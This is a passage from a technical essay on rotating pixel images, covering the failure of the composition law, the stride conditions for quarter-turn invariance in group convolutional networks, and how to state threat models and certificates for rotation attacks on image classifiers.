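In three dimensions, Krötzsch and colleagues use the oscillator method to rotate a cube of pixels by rotating stacks of planes about successive axes. Each rotation is exactly reversible, but, as with the shears, applying two in succession generally gives a different result from the single rotation that should equal the two combined.

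### Why an exact action needs negative weights

The ripples of the oscillator method come from negative weights, and a short proof shows that no linear rule can avoid such weights. A better choice of patterns therefore cannot remove the ripples.

If T_θ and T_(−θ) are matrices without negative entries and each undoes the other, then no output pixel of T_θ can blend two input pixels. Write a(p, q) for the weight that T_θ gives to input pixel q when it computes output pixel p, and b(q, r) for the corresponding weights of T_(−θ). Suppose output pixel p blends two input pixels q and q′, so that a(p, q) and a(p, q′) are both positive. Since T_θ T_(−θ) is the identity, the sum of a(p, s) b(s, r) over all pixels s must be zero for every pixel r other than p. No term is negative, so every term is zero, and therefore b(q, r) and b(q′, r) are zero. T_(−θ) then computes both q and q′ from pixel p alone,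 so its outputs at q and q′ are always in the same ratio. It therefore has no inverse, which contradicts the assumption.

So every output pixel copies a single input pixel, possibly multiplied by a factor, and no two output pixels copy the same one. With bilinear or nearest-neighbour weights, each output pixel's weights add up to 1, or to less near a black border, so no factor exceeds 1. Each factor in T_θ must also multiply with the matching factor in T_(−θ) to give 1, so all the factors are 1 and each T_θ is a permutation of the pixels.

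If every rotation angle is assigned a permutation of the pixels and the composition law holds, every one of those permutations must be the identity. Any permutation of N² pixels returns every pixel to its place when repeated M times, where M is the factorial of N². By the composition law, T_θ equals T_(θ/M) applied M times, so T_θ is the identity. On a 3 by 3 array, for example, a quarter turn would equal 362,880 repetitions of a smaller turn, which would leave all nine pixels in place. The argument does not apply to the eight-fold ring because its group contains no turn smaller than 45 degrees.

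Rules with nonnegative weights that add up to more than 1 could multiply pixels by factors, but only if the rules change abruptly with the angle. If T_θ varies continuously, the factors are bounded over all angles, but repeating T_θ or T_(−θ) would make any factor other than 1 grow without limit. A linear action of all rotations that is continuous in the angle and moves anything must therefore have negative weights. Negative weights are not sufficient, since the bicubic rule has them and still does not compose.

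If an output pixel gives input pixel q a negative weight, then rotating an image that is black except at q produces a negative value at that output pixel, which is outside the allowed range.

A nonlinear rule can keep every pixel value between 0 and 1 and still satisfy the composition law. It subtracts mid-grey, 0.5, from every pixel, applies an exact linear rotation, rescales the result so that its largest deviation from zero is the same as before the rotation, and adds 0.5 back. The composition law holds because the linear rotation commutes with rescaling, and because rotating in two steps gives the same largest deviation as rotating once by the total angle. However, the picture's contrast changes with the angle, so a detail may fade at 45 degrees and recover at 90.

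No such adjustment helps once the program rounds to grey levels. There are finitely many 8-bit N × N images, 256 to the power N². A group action permutes them, so the argument from repeated permutations applies to these images as it did to the pixels, whether or not the rule is linear. The only exact action of all rotations on 8-bit images therefore leaves every image unchanged. The same is true of images with floating-point values, which are also finite in number, but there the composition law fails only by rounding errors far too small to see.

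## What a claim of exact rotation invariance can mean

A classifier can be invariant under maps that do not form a group, so the failure of the composition law does not by itself rule out exact rotation invariance. The meaning of a claim of exact invariance depends on which rotations it covers. For quarter turns, a designer can prove it if every layer of the network treats the pixel grid symmetrically. For other angles, the proofs usually concern images on the continuous plane, and a program that works on pixels achieves the proven invariance only up to some error. Exact invariance under the pixel rotations T_θ, for every possible array, is a much stronger requirement. With bilinear interpolation and black padding, the score of a classifier that meets it can depend on almost nothing in the image.

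### Invariance to quarter turns

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. A convolution slides a small k by k square of weights, the *kernel*, over its input. At each position, it records the weighted sum of the pixels under the kernel. The *stride* s is the distance between neighbouring positions, so a stride of 2 makes the output's sides about half as long as the input's.

In 2016, Cohen and Welling proposed the standard way to build quarter-turn symmetry into a network. A *group convolution* applies each kernel in four orientations and keeps all four outputs. If the image turns by 90 degrees, the kernel turned by 90 degrees covers the same values that the upright kernel covered before. Each output therefore turns with the image and moves to the next of the four orientations. The network then averages each output over all positions and keeps the largest of the four averages.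 A quarter turn only reorders these averages, so the result stays the same.

This argument assumes that the kernel stops at corresponding places before and after the turn. Number the pixels of a row from 0 to i − 1. The kernel's windows start at 0, s, 2s and so on, for as long as they fit. A quarter turn exchanges rows and columns and reverses one of the two directions, so that position x becomes i − 1 − x. The window from sx to sx + k − 1 then covers the positions from i − k − sx to i − 1 − sx. The layer has a window there only if i − k − sx is a multiple of s, which means that s must divide i − k:

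(i − k) mod s = 0.

Edixhoven and colleagues derive this condition and require it of every layer. When it fails, the layer doesn't read the last few columns on the right and rows at the bottom, and a quarter turn moves different parts of the picture into that unread strip. For example, a layer that takes the maximum of each 2 by 2 block, with stride 2, never reads the last row and column of a 5 by 5 array. If a layer first pads the image with p pixels on every side, i + 2p replaces i in the condition. The condition always holds with stride 1.

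### An image of 32 pixels and one of 33

Edixhoven and colleagues tested the condition by training a network to tell one particular image from the same image after a quarter turn, which an exactly invariant network cannot do. The network had one group convolution with a 3 by 3 kernel, stride 2 and one pixel of padding, followed by the averaging and the maximum, and a final layer with two outputs. It learned the task perfectly with an image of 32 by 32 pixels, but the same architecture could not do it with 33 by 33 pixels. The condition predicts both results, since 32 − 3 is odd and 33 − 3 is even. The padding adds 2 to each difference, which does not change whether the stride divides it.

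A small example shows where the information comes from. With this padding, the windows are centred on the even-numbered pixels from 0 to 30 in each direction of the 32-pixel image. Reversing a direction sends x to 31 − x, which turns even numbers into odd ones. Suppose the kernel copies its centre pixel and the image is black except for the pixel in row 0 and column 0. The layer copies that pixel to its output. A clockwise quarter turn moves the pixel to row 0 and column 31, where no window is centred, so the output is zero everywhere. In the 33-pixel image, x goes to 32 − x, even numbers stay even, and the layer copies the pixel whichever corner it is in.

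Networks also learn to use this leak when they are not explicitly trained to. The researchers trained a group-convolution network on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, at the usual 224 by 224 pixels. During training they measured the *equivariance error*, the difference between the layer outputs for a rotated image and the rotated outputs for the original. In the last part of the network, this error first fell and then rose rapidly above its level in the untrained network. They draw the same conclusion from PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue images with no natural upright position, although their text and plot caption contradict each other on whether the error there fell or rose late in training.

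The effect on accuracy was large. The researchers chose input sizes that satisfied or violated the condition and tested each network on the ordinary test images and on all four quarter turns of them.

| Network | CIFAR-10, upright | CIFAR-10, four turns | ImageNet, upright | ImageNet, four turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutions | 93.20% | 52.68% | 70.00% | 48.10% |
| Group convolutions, condition violated | 94.80% | 79.19% | 72.48% | 60.01% |
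| Group convolutions, condition satisfied | 93.41% | 93.41% | 72.55% | 72.55% |

Only the networks in the last row score the same on upright and rotated images, as invariance requires. On CIFAR-10, the leaky network scores 1.4 points higher than the invariant one on upright photographs. Photographs have a usual orientation, which a network can use if it can detect it.

The right input size depends on the architecture. An odd kernel with stride 2 needs an odd input size, so it fails at 224, while 2 by 2 blocks with stride 2 need an even one. An input 225 pixels on a side works for a network that halves its grid five times, each time with an odd kernel and enough padding to centre a window on the first and last pixels. The sides are then 225, 113, 57, 29, 15 and 8, so every layer that halves the grid starts from an odd number.

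Zaheer, Holston and Park (2026), in *REViT*, report a case that fits the condition. Their network combines group convolutions with attention, in which each part of the image weighs information from the other parts. On three datasets, the first layer had an equivariance error of exactly zero for quarter turns. After the remaining layers, the mean absolute error was about 0.00002 to 0.00004, which one would expect from adding floating-point numbers in a different order. For the tissue images, which are 96 pixels on a side, they also built a version whose first layer has a stride of 2. Its first-layer error for quarter turns was 0.029, and about 0.5 per cent of its labels changed when the image turned. They attribute this to aggressive downsizing, but the stride condition gives a more specific reason, because 96 minus an odd kernel size is odd and so not divisible by the stride.

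### From the plane to the grid

Group convolutions with more orientations, or with a continuum of them, aim at finer angles. A *steerable convolution* compares the neighbourhood of each point with a filter w at every orientation φ:

F(x, φ) = ∫ f(x + r_φ y) w(y) dy.

Replacing f with R_θ f changes the integrand to f(r_(−θ) x + r_(φ−θ) y) w(y), so the new output at (x, φ) equals the old output at (r_(−θ) x, φ − θ). The output rotates with the picture and its orientations shift by θ, so on the plane this layer is exactly equivariant for every angle.

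On a grid, the rotated filter points fall between pixel centres, so the program has to interpolate. It also has to replace the integral over directions with a sum over n_a directions. Kundu and Kondor (2025), in *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions*, bound the resulting error. They assume that the interpolated value is a weighted sum of pixel values, that the weights stay the same when everything shifts by whole pixels, and that the weights, their absolute sums and the learned filter coefficients are bounded. They also assume that moving the sampling position by a distance d changes any weight by at most a constant times d^α, for some α between 0 and 1. Bilinear weights have α = 1. Nearest-neighbour weights jump from 1 to 0, so they have α = 0.

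The theorem compares the output of a layer with the output obtained by rotating the image, applying the layer and rotating back. For a rotation by θ about the origin of the grid, the two differ at any pixel by at most

C (2Δ(θ) + n_a^(−α)) Σ |f(y)|,

where the sum runs over all pixels of the layer's input f. The constant C depends on the filter's radius, the interpolation rule and the bound on the coefficients, but not on the image. The quantity Δ(θ) is the largest change that sampling and interpolating again can make, at any point, to a rotated image of a single pixel of value 1. It measures the same step, (J S − Id) R_θ J, that produces the composition error.

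At quarter turns Δ is zero. Kundu and Kondor show separately that the layer is exactly equivariant at these angles if the turn also maps the n_a directions onto themselves, which requires n_a to be a multiple of four. At 45 degrees Δ is large, at least 0.62 for the bilinear rule, because sampling and interpolating again lowered the peak from 1 to 0.379 in the earlier 5 by 5 example.

The remaining term shrinks as 1/n_a with bilinear interpolation, so doubling the number of directions halves it. But it is always 1 with nearest-neighbour interpolation, and adding directions does not improve the bound. The actual nearest-neighbour error may still shrink, because the theorem gives only an upper limit.

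Increasing the number of pixels, as opposed to the number of directions, does not shrink the bound. The theorem assumes nothing about how smooth the image is, so it must hold even for a single bright pixel on a black background. The error laws for smooth scenes do fall with the pixel spacing, but they require the scene to be smooth. The bound is also very loose because it sums over all pixels. For a 29 by 29 array with an average value of 0.5, the sum is about 420 before it is multiplied by C. The theorem shows which sources of error exist and when each one vanishes. It cannot establish that a particular classifier's prediction stays the same when the image is rotated, because that would also require following the error through all the later layers.

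### Why exact invariance leaves almost nothing

Suppose a score h satisfies h(T_45 x) = h(x) for every array x. Then h gives the same value after any number of turns. If rotation were a group action, eight turns would return the original image, and this would be harmless. But with bilinear weights and black padding, repeated turns make the image fade to black.

Treating the weights as probabilities shows why. The new value at pixel p is a weighted average of the four pixels around q = r_(−45) p, and the weights add up to 1 if the black positions outside the frame are included. A walker starts at p. In each step, it applies r_(−45) to its position, then jumps to one of the four surrounding pixel centres with probability equal to that centre's weight. The value at p after n turns is the average original brightness at the place the walker reaches after n steps, counting zero if the walker has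 left the frame on the way.

The walker drifts outwards. Bilinear weights preserve average positions, so the mean position after the jump is q, which is as far from the centre as p. The mean squared distance is larger, because the jump scatters the walker around q. If a and b are the fractions by which q lies to the right of and above the lower left of the four pixels, the mean squared distance after the step is

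|p|² + a(1 − a) + b(1 − b).

The last two terms are never negative, and both are zero only if q is a pixel centre. Let N be even, so that every coordinate of a pixel centre is a whole number plus one half. For p = (x, y), the first coordinate of q is (x + y)/√2. Since x + y is a whole number, this coordinate is either 0 or irrational, so q is never a pixel centre and the walker always scatters. The frame has finitely many pixels, so there is a smallest increase v > 0, and the mean squared distance grows by at least v in every step that starts inside the frame.

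That growth cannot continue, since a walker who has just left the frame is still within a fixed distance of the centre. The average number of steps inside the frame is therefore finite, and the chance of still being inside after n steps tends to zero. After n turns, no pixel is brighter than this chance times the brightest original value, so applying T_45 repeatedly turns every image black in the limit.

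Suppose h is continuous, meaning that small enough changes in the pixels change the score arbitrarily little. Then h(x) equals the score of the black image for every image x, so h is constant. The scores of ordinary neural networks are continuous.

For one of the four central pixels, p = (0.5, 0.5) and q = (0.707, 0). The walker stays in the column at 0.5 with probability 0.793 and moves to the column at 1.5 with probability 0.207, which raises the mean squared distance from 0.5 to 0.914. Over a larger area the fractions a and b spread evenly, and the average increase is about a third of a squared pixel per turn. From the centre of a 28 by 28 image, the walker takes roughly 3 × 14², or about 590, turns to reach the edge. Because the fading is slow, the argument rules out exact invariance but not approximate invariance. A score that changes by at most 0.001 at each turn could still change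 by more than 0.5 over those 590 turns.

If N is odd, the centre of rotation is a pixel centre, and a walker there never moves. At every other pixel, x + y and y − x are not both zero, so a walker scatters until it reaches the centre or leaves the frame. Under repeated rotation, the image therefore fades to a fixed blurred spot whose brightness is proportional to the centre pixel. On a 3 by 3 array whose centre pixel is 1, the limit is 0.293 at the middle of each edge and 0.172 in the corners, whatever the other eight pixels were. A continuous score that is exactly invariant can depend only on the centre pixel, so photographs of two different animals must get the same score if their centre pixels are equally bright.

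The conclusion depends on the details of T_θ:

- A circular mask does not help, because the walker leaves the circle as well.
- With edge padding the walker never leaves the array. One weighted average of the pixels is then exactly invariant, with weights equal to the long-run share of time that the walker spends at each pixel.
- Under unitary rotation the Euclidean length of the image never changes, so it is an exactly invariant score that is not constant.
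- Rounding to 8 bits can stop the fading just short of black. In a 2 by 2 array with every pixel at grey level 2, a turn of 45 degrees gives 1.59, which rounds back to 2.

### Weaker claims that survive

One reply to the fading argument is to claim invariance only for unrotated photographs, since nobody needs a score to be invariant on arrays that have already been rotated 590 times. The claim is then that a score h satisfies h(T_θ x) = h(x) for every θ and every photograph x in some collection. The fading argument fails at the second rotation, because T_45 x is not in the collection. Such scores exist for any finite collection in which no rotated version of one photograph equals a rotated version of another. The rotated versions of each photograph form a closed curve in the space of arrays, and these curves do not touch, so a continuous function can take a different constant value on each.

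This weaker claim is reasonable, but it no longer follows from the design of the network and has to be established separately for each photograph. The collection is also hard to define. Scanners and photo editors straighten pictures by resampling them, so a file that looks like an unrotated photograph may be the output of an earlier T_θ, and the array contains no record of this.

Another reply is that users need only the label, not the scores, to stay the same when the image is rotated. A label jumps from one class to another, so it is not continuous, and the argument does not rule out exactly invariant labels that differ between images. One example, though useless as a classifier, is whether repeated 45-degree turns ever make the array exactly black.

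Exact invariance still causes problems near black for a classifier that uses more than one label. If the classifier labels x "cat" and its label is exactly invariant for every array, then it also labels every T_45 T_45 … T_45 x "cat", and these arrays come arbitrarily close to black. The same is true of "dog" and every other class the classifier uses, so it must still tell cats from dogs among arrays that differ from black by far less than one grey level. A classifier that gives all nearly black arrays the same label can therefore be exactly invariant only if it gives every array that label. An invariant label is much easier to achieve for some images than for all, because scores can change a little without changing the label.

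### Averaging over rotated copies

A popular way to make any network invariant is to run it on several rotated copies of the image and average the results. With n copies at steps of α = 360/n degrees, the averaged score is

A(x) = (1/n) Σ h(T_(kα) x), with k from 0 to n − 1.

The usual proof of invariance substitutes T_α x for x. Each term becomes h(T_(kα) T_α x), which equals h(T_((k+1)α) x) by the composition law. These are the same n terms in a different order, so the average is unchanged. The proof works for any network h, but it relies on the composition law.

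For pixel rotations, that step can leave an error in each term. If h changes by at most L for each unit of Euclidean distance between two arrays, then A(T_α x) differs from A(x) by at most L times the average composition error over the n pairs of turns. With n = 4, all the turns are quarter turns, so A is exactly invariant to them. With n = 8, half of the pairs consist of a 45-degree turn followed by a quarter turn or no turn, and these compose exactly. The other four pairs combine two interpolated turns and do not compose exactly.

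If h is continuous, then so is A, however many copies it averages. A continuous A that is exactly invariant under T_45 on every array must be constant or, for odd N, depend only on the centre pixel. Averaging h over repeated 45-degree turns does give exact invariance in the limit as the number of turns grows, but for even N that limit is always the score of the black image.

*EquiVLA* (2026) adds rotational symmetry to a robot controller that passes its camera picture through a pretrained image network. The network outputs a grid of vectors, one for each square patch of the picture. The system feeds eight copies of the picture, rotated in steps of 45 degrees, through this network and averages the outputs. The paper uses the substitution above to argue that one such average is exactly invariant for any network. This is true for continuous images and for quarter turns. But the robot's program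 rotates arrays of pixels, and at 45 degrees these rotations do not satisfy the composition law that the proof uses.

The same analysis also accounts for the rounding of patch positions. To average outputs that keep their positions, the system has to move each patch's vector back to where the patch came from, and it rounds that position to the nearest patch. Two rounded moves need not equal one rounded move by the combined angle, just as with nearest-neighbour pixels. For the worst pair of turns, the results differ at 68 of 196 patches on a 14 by 14 grid and at 328 of 1,024 on a 32 by 32 grid, about a third in both cases. For pairs of quarter turns they never differ. *EquiVLA* bounds the error of the averaged output by the largest mismatch times the largest output of the image network. This bound covers the rounding of patch positions but omits the composition error of the pixels, because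 its proof again replaces two rotations of the picture by one.

The measured benefit is still large. Over 500 test scenes and eight rotations, the controller's movements in a rotated scene differed from its rotated movements in the original scene by an average of 7.75 without built-in symmetry and 0.28 with the full system. This is strong evidence for approximate symmetry, and the remaining 0.28 is what one would expect from a system that is exact only at quarter turns.

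### Turning the image upright first

The alternative to averaging is to estimate the image's angle a(x), undo it, and classify T_(−a(x)) x. The artificial mental rotation described earlier works in this way. Suppose that the estimate is perfect, so that a(T_θ x) = a(x) + θ. For the rotated image the program computes

T_(−a(x)−θ) T_θ x,

which the composition law would reduce to T_(−a(x)) x, the same array as for the original image. With pixels the two arrays differ by a composition error, even though the estimator made no mistake.

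If a photograph is already upright, so that a(x) = 0, the program leaves it unchanged and classifies a sharp, complete picture. If someone has first turned the photograph by 30 degrees, the program turns it back and classifies a picture that two interpolations have blurred and that has lost its corners. The two pictures have the same orientation but are different arrays, so the classifier's outputs may differ. In practice, the angle estimate also has some error.

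### Separating the damage from the network's error

When a network's output changes under a 45-degree rotation, the cause may be the network itself or damage to the input from the rotation. Zaheer and colleagues measured the equivariance error of their networks on 1,024 test images per dataset, for every rotation in each network's symmetry group. Networks built for steps of 45 degrees had a mean first-layer error of 0.0013 on rotated digits, 0.0029 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0035 on tissue images. The error before the final classification step ranged from 0.019 to 0.044. They attribute the first-layer error to interpolation of the input.

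The paper's published figures support this attribution more strongly than its text indicates. Of the seven nonzero rotations by multiples of 45 degrees, three are quarter turns. If the error is zero at these three and equal at the other four, the standard deviation should be √(3/4), or 0.866, times the mean. For the digits, the reported standard deviation is 0.001102 and the mean is 0.001272, a ratio of 0.866. The ratio for CIFAR-10 is 0.867. For steps of 30 degrees, three of the eleven rotations are quarter turns, so the ratio should be √(3/8), or 0.612, and the digits give 0.612. The first-layer error therefore comes entirely from angles that are not quarter turns. The figures still do not show how much of that error the layer adds, because the experiment has no measurement without a network.

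*Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) supplies that control using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two descriptions of the same set of images. For each description, CKA tabulates the similarity between every pair of images, and it equals 1 if the two tables agree up to scale. Rearranging the pixels of all images in the same way leaves the table unchanged, so a quarter turn gives exactly 1. The value of 1 − CKA between raw images and their rotated copies therefore measures the effect of the rotation itself on the data, with no network involved. When computed on the output of a network layer, 1 − CKA also includes the layer's own contribution.

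They applied this to 128 images of handwritten digits and a layer built for 16 rotations, in steps of 22.5 degrees. All values are 1 − CKA, given to five decimal places.

| Grid | 22.5°, pixels only | 22.5°, layer output | 45°, pixels only | 45°, layer output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 by 29 | 0.00011 | 0.00032 | 0.00013 | 0.00054 |
| 57 by 57 | 0.00000 | 0.00004 | 0.00000 | 0.00005 |
| 113 by 113 | 0.00000 | 0.00000 | 0.00000 | 0.00000 |

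At quarter turns every value was exactly zero. On the smallest grid the layer's error was two to four times the damage to the input, so the layer amplifies the damage. On finer grids, where a digit of the same shape is smoother relative to the pixels, both the error and the damage round to zero at this precision. Schlesinger and colleagues conclude that the error at these 16 angles is a sampling artefact and not a property of the network. Between these angles, the error peaks at 0.04 for this kind of network and at 0.51 for one with no built-in rotations. These peaks are several hundred to several thousand times the damage to the pixels, so the network causes them.

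Rotation can do more damage than the small numbers in the table indicate. The researchers also computed the relative equivariance error, the length of the difference between the two layer outputs divided by the length of the output. For 256 digits turned by 2 radians, about 115 degrees, this error was 0.134, while CKA was an almost perfect 0.9994. When they kept only some positions of the output, as a stride does, the error rose to 0.217, and blurring the output first reduced it to 0.153. CKA stayed between 0.9989 and 0.9995 throughout. It did fall to about 0.07 or below when they matched the outputs with the wrong images, so it was not insensitive to everything. Interpolation changes every image slightly but leaves the similarities between images almost unchanged, and CKA measures only those similarities.

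The control therefore gives better evidence of the error's source than of its size. There is no raw-pixel measurement in the same unit to compare with the 13 per cent relative error, so it remains unknown how much of the error at that angle comes from the rotation and how much from the network.

Predicted labels are more stable than either measure suggests. Zaheer and colleagues rotated test images by random angles between 0 and 360 degrees and flipped half of them. Their networks kept the same label for 96 to almost 100 per cent of the images, depending on the symmetry group, compared with 85 per cent for a transformer without built-in symmetry.

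## How to state a rotation threat model

Random rotations are a weak test, because a network that keeps its label for 96 per cent of randomly rotated images may still change it at one particular angle, and an attacker will look for that angle. Engstrom and colleagues let an attacker choose any rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction, together with a shift of up to about a tenth of the image size. The accuracy of ordinary classifiers fell from 93 to 3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 76 to 31 per cent on ImageNet.

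Proving that a classifier withstands such an attacker requires an exact description of the set of arrays the attacker may submit. This description is called a *threat model*, and the set is written A(x) for an original x. A *certificate* is a proof, or a statistical guarantee at a stated confidence, that the classifier gives the same label to every array in A(x). "The attacker may rotate the image by up to 30 degrees" does not determine A(x), because it gives the allowed angles but not the function that computes the rotated image. *TSS* specifies both, using a function φ(x, α) that computes the altered image and a set of parameters α from which the attacker may choose.

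### What the angle leaves open

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) defines a geometric transformation as a sequence of three operations: a movement of points, an interpolation scheme and a change of pixel intensity. A rotation's angle and centre specify only the movement of points, so a full threat model also needs to state the interpolation scheme and the intensity change.

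The angle range can be ambiguous. It may be one-sided, like the range from 0 to 5 degrees in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, and it may include every angle or only a sample. For small images, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) bound the error over a whole range of angles in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*. This took too much computation for ImageNet, so they used the largest error among ten random angles. They point out that the resulting certificate formally holds only against attackers who pick angles at random. The range should also exclude rotations that change the correct label, such as turning a 6 by 180 degrees into a 9.

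Moving the centre of rotation by even a fraction of a pixel changes the result. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) write out the whole pixel rotation as formulas, which is good practice because readers can check it. As printed, the formulas number the pixels of a row from 1 to n and put the centre at n/2, half a pixel from the middle. This may be only a slip in notation, but a program that followed the formulas literally would shift the picture by 0.37 pixels at 30 degrees and produce different arrays from one that rotates about the middle.

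The interpolation rule, the padding and the output size also change the array. The padding rule can determine whether a proof succeeds. For sideways camera turns of up to 2.5 degrees, which also bring padding into the frame, *Lipschitz Optimization* certified 34 per cent of its CIFAR-10 test images with black padding and 42 per cent with reflection padding.

Rounding to 8 bits changes each value by at most half a grey level, but a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, rounding can therefore move the array by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.76. A proof about the unrounded array T_θ x doesn't cover the file the attacker saves unless it allows for this distance. Fischer and colleagues include rounding in their error bounds.

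The order of resizing and rotating matters because the two operations do not commute on pixels. Fischer and colleagues resize ImageNet photographs to 512 pixels on the shorter side before rotating them. If someone instead rotates a photograph of 4,000 pixels and then shrinks it, the interpolation blurs the picture on the scale of the smaller, original pixels, so the result is a sharper array that their proof does not cover.

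Either the attacker's program or the classifier can apply a mask or a blur. If the attacker's program blackens the corners, the threat model excludes an attacker who leaves them unchanged. If the classifier blackens the corners of every input, the attacker can put anything there. Fischer and colleagues apply a circular mask and a slight blur before classification, and they note that these steps preserve the guarantee as long as they are applied consistently.

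The threat model must also specify how many times the attacker may rotate the image and what else he may do to it. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) compares an attacker who may rotate and shift an image and then change every pixel by up to ε with one who may make either the spatial change or the pixel changes, but not both. The first attacker can produce many more arrays. With bilinear weights and black padding, assuming that the pixel changes come last does not weaken the attacker. If δ is a change of at most ε per pixel, then T_θ(x + δ) = T_θ x + T_θ δ, and T_θ δ is also at most ε per pixel because each of its values is a weighted average. With bicubic weights, T_θ δ can exceed ε, so the threat model must specify the order.

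### Three attackers and one photograph

Suppose a photograph shows a curtain whose brightness rises and falls smoothly every eight pixels. Three attackers who are each allowed to rotate the photograph by up to 30 degrees can produce quite different pixel arrays.

One attacker tilts the camera and takes the picture again. The new array is S R_30 f, where f is the scene. The curtain keeps its full contrast if the sensor is ideal, and the corners show parts of the room that the first photograph left out. *Lipschitz Optimization* shows that rolling a camera without lens distortion about its viewing direction rotates the image exactly, whatever the focal length. The scene does not have to be flat, provided the camera's centre stays in place. Tilting a handheld camera usually moves its centre as well, so nearby objects shift against the background.

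The paper nevertheless uses the geometry of a camera but computes the new pixel values from the old file, with interpolation and padding, as photo-editing software does. To cover real camera movement, a prover needs to know the scene, since many scenes give the same original photograph but different tilted ones. The MetaRoom benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) stores indoor scenes as dense clouds of points and computes each image by projecting the points into a camera at the new position. But it covers only a very small range of movement, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.

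Another attacker rotates the file once and submits T_30 x. Its corners are padding, and the curtain's wave keeps about 90 per cent of its energy. As the angle varies, the arrays this attacker can submit form a single curve in the space of all arrays.

The remaining attacker rotates the file repeatedly. If he turns it by 30 degrees and back ten times, the curtain hangs straight again, but its wave keeps only about an eighth of its energy, even though the net rotation never exceeds 30 degrees. With bilinear weights, black padding and an even number of pixels per side, repeating this brings the picture as close to black as he wants, apart from rounding. The earlier argument about the walker who drifts out of the frame still applies, because a rotation by −30 degrees scatters the walker just as one by 30 degrees does. If a classifier gives every nearly black array the same label, only images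 that already have that label can be certified against an unlimited number of turns. The threat model therefore needs to cap the number of rotations, since a cap on the net angle doesn't prevent this attack.

*TSS* calls a transformation *resolvable* if applying it twice always equals applying it once with some other parameter. Gaussian blur is resolvable because two blurs equal one stronger blur. An attacker who may repeat a resolvable transformation gains at most a wider range of parameters. Pixel rotation is not resolvable, so repeating it gives the attacker images that no single rotation produces. Both *TSS* and Cohen et al. certify against a single application.

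### Why a proof about the received image can miss the original

Most work on attacks measures them by distance: the attacker may submit any array within a distance r of the original. In that setting, a defender who sees only the altered image x′ can still reach a conclusion about the original x:

1. The attacker moved x by at most r, so x′ is within r of x.
2. Distance is symmetric, so x is within r of x′.
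3. The defender proves that the classifier gives one label to every array within r of x′.
4. So x and x′ have the same label.

The corresponding argument for rotations is:

1. The attacker rotated x once by an allowed angle γ, so x′ = T_γ x.
2. Some allowed rotation takes x′ back to x.
3. The defender proves that the classifier gives one label to T_β x′ for every allowed β.
4. So x and x′ have the same label.

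The second premise is false for pixel rotations. Fischer and colleagues explain that rotating x′ by −γ does not return x, because of interpolation. This rules out only the angle −γ, and the premise would still hold if some other angle worked. But no angle works for the 5 by 5 array with a single pixel of value 1 after a bilinear rotation of 45 degrees. That rotation leaves no value above 0.586, and bilinear averaging never raises the maximum, so no further rotation or sequence of rotations can bring back the 1.

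The original is then not in the set of arrays the defender checked. It may well have the same label as x′, but the proof does not establish that.

The premise holds if T_(−γ) undoes T_γ and the range contains −γ whenever it contains γ, even without the full composition law. Quarter turns and the unitary rotations of Urzúa and Wolf meet the first condition. A range from 0 to 5 degrees fails the second, so the argument would fail for that range even with continuous images.

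### Known originals and received images

Two different guarantees follow, depending on what the defender has in hand.

If the defender has the original x, he can prove that the classifier correctly labels T_θ x for every allowed θ. Cohen and colleagues start from a correctly classified test image and show that the true class keeps the highest score over the whole range of angles. Fischer and colleagues call such a guarantee *distributional*. The defender certifies a set of test images in advance and expects about the same share of new images to be robust. He proves nothing about any particular image that arrives later, since it may already be a rotated version of an original he has never seen.

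If the defender has only a received image x′, he needs what Fischer and colleagues call an *individual* guarantee. He has to consider every array that could have been the original, which is the set

{x : T_γ x = x′ for some allowed γ},

and show that the classifier gives all of them the label it gives x′. This establishes that the attack changed nothing. It doesn't establish that the label is right, because the classifier may have been wrong about the original too.

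The set of possible originals can be large, partly because the corners that left the frame could have held anything. A classifier that masks its input to a circle avoids this problem by ignoring the corners, but blending still leaves some uncertainty inside the circle. In one example from Fischer and colleagues, knowing that the angle was between 23 and 26 degrees narrows the original brightness of a certain pixel only to between 0.73 and 1. But many angles have no possible original, so the defender can drop them.

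Fischer and colleagues warn that regulators in particular need to understand exactly which property a method certifies. A figure such as "50 per cent certified at 30 degrees" can come from either guarantee, but a system that has to certify each incoming image needs the individual one.

### Certificates do not chain

Suppose a defender has a certificate for all rotations of x by up to 30 degrees, and another for all rotations of T_30 x by up to 30 degrees. Both sets contain T_30 x, so the classifier gives every image in them the same label. If pixel rotations composed, the two sets together would cover every rotation of x from −30 to 60 degrees.

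These certificates do not cover T_60 x. The second set contains T_30 T_30 x, which is a different array. For the single bright pixel on the 5 by 5 grid, the two arrays are 0.295 apart with bilinear weights, about half the length of T_60 x, which is 0.595. The second certificate protects x against some attackers who rotate twice, but it does not cover an attacker who rotates once by 60 degrees.

Splitting a range of angles into parts, by contrast, is valid. For handwritten digits, Cohen and colleagues divide the range from −30 to 30 degrees into sixty one-degree intervals and verify each separately. Each proof covers single rotations of the same image x, so the sixty proofs together cover the range without using the composition law.

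A chain can also work if the second certificate covers every array within some distance of each T_β T_30 x, and that distance is at least the composition error.

### When 45 degrees is enough

Quarter turns allow one extension beyond the certified range. Let h be the label that a classifier gives, and suppose that h(T_90 y) = h(y) for every array y. Suppose also that a certificate shows h(T_θ x) = h(x) for all θ from −45 to 45 degrees. Any angle φ is a multiple of 90 degrees plus such a θ, so φ = 90k + θ. Because quarter turns compose exactly with any rotation that comes before them, T_φ x is T_θ x followed by k quarter turns. Therefore

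h(T_φ x) = h(T_θ x) = h(x),

and the classifier gives x the same label at every angle.

The argument has conditions:

- The invariance to quarter turns must hold for every array, because the proof applies it to T_θ x and not to x. For a convolutional network, this means that every layer satisfies the stride condition of Edixhoven and colleagues.
- The array must be square, and the rotation must be about its middle.
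- Every step between the rotation and the classifier must treat the four sides alike. For example, cutting 224 pixels out of 255 removes 15 on one side and 16 on the other, which breaks the symmetry.
- The program must compute T_(90+θ) as a quarter turn of T_θ x, or the certificate must allow for the tiny differences that arise when it calculates the sine and cosine of 90 + θ directly.

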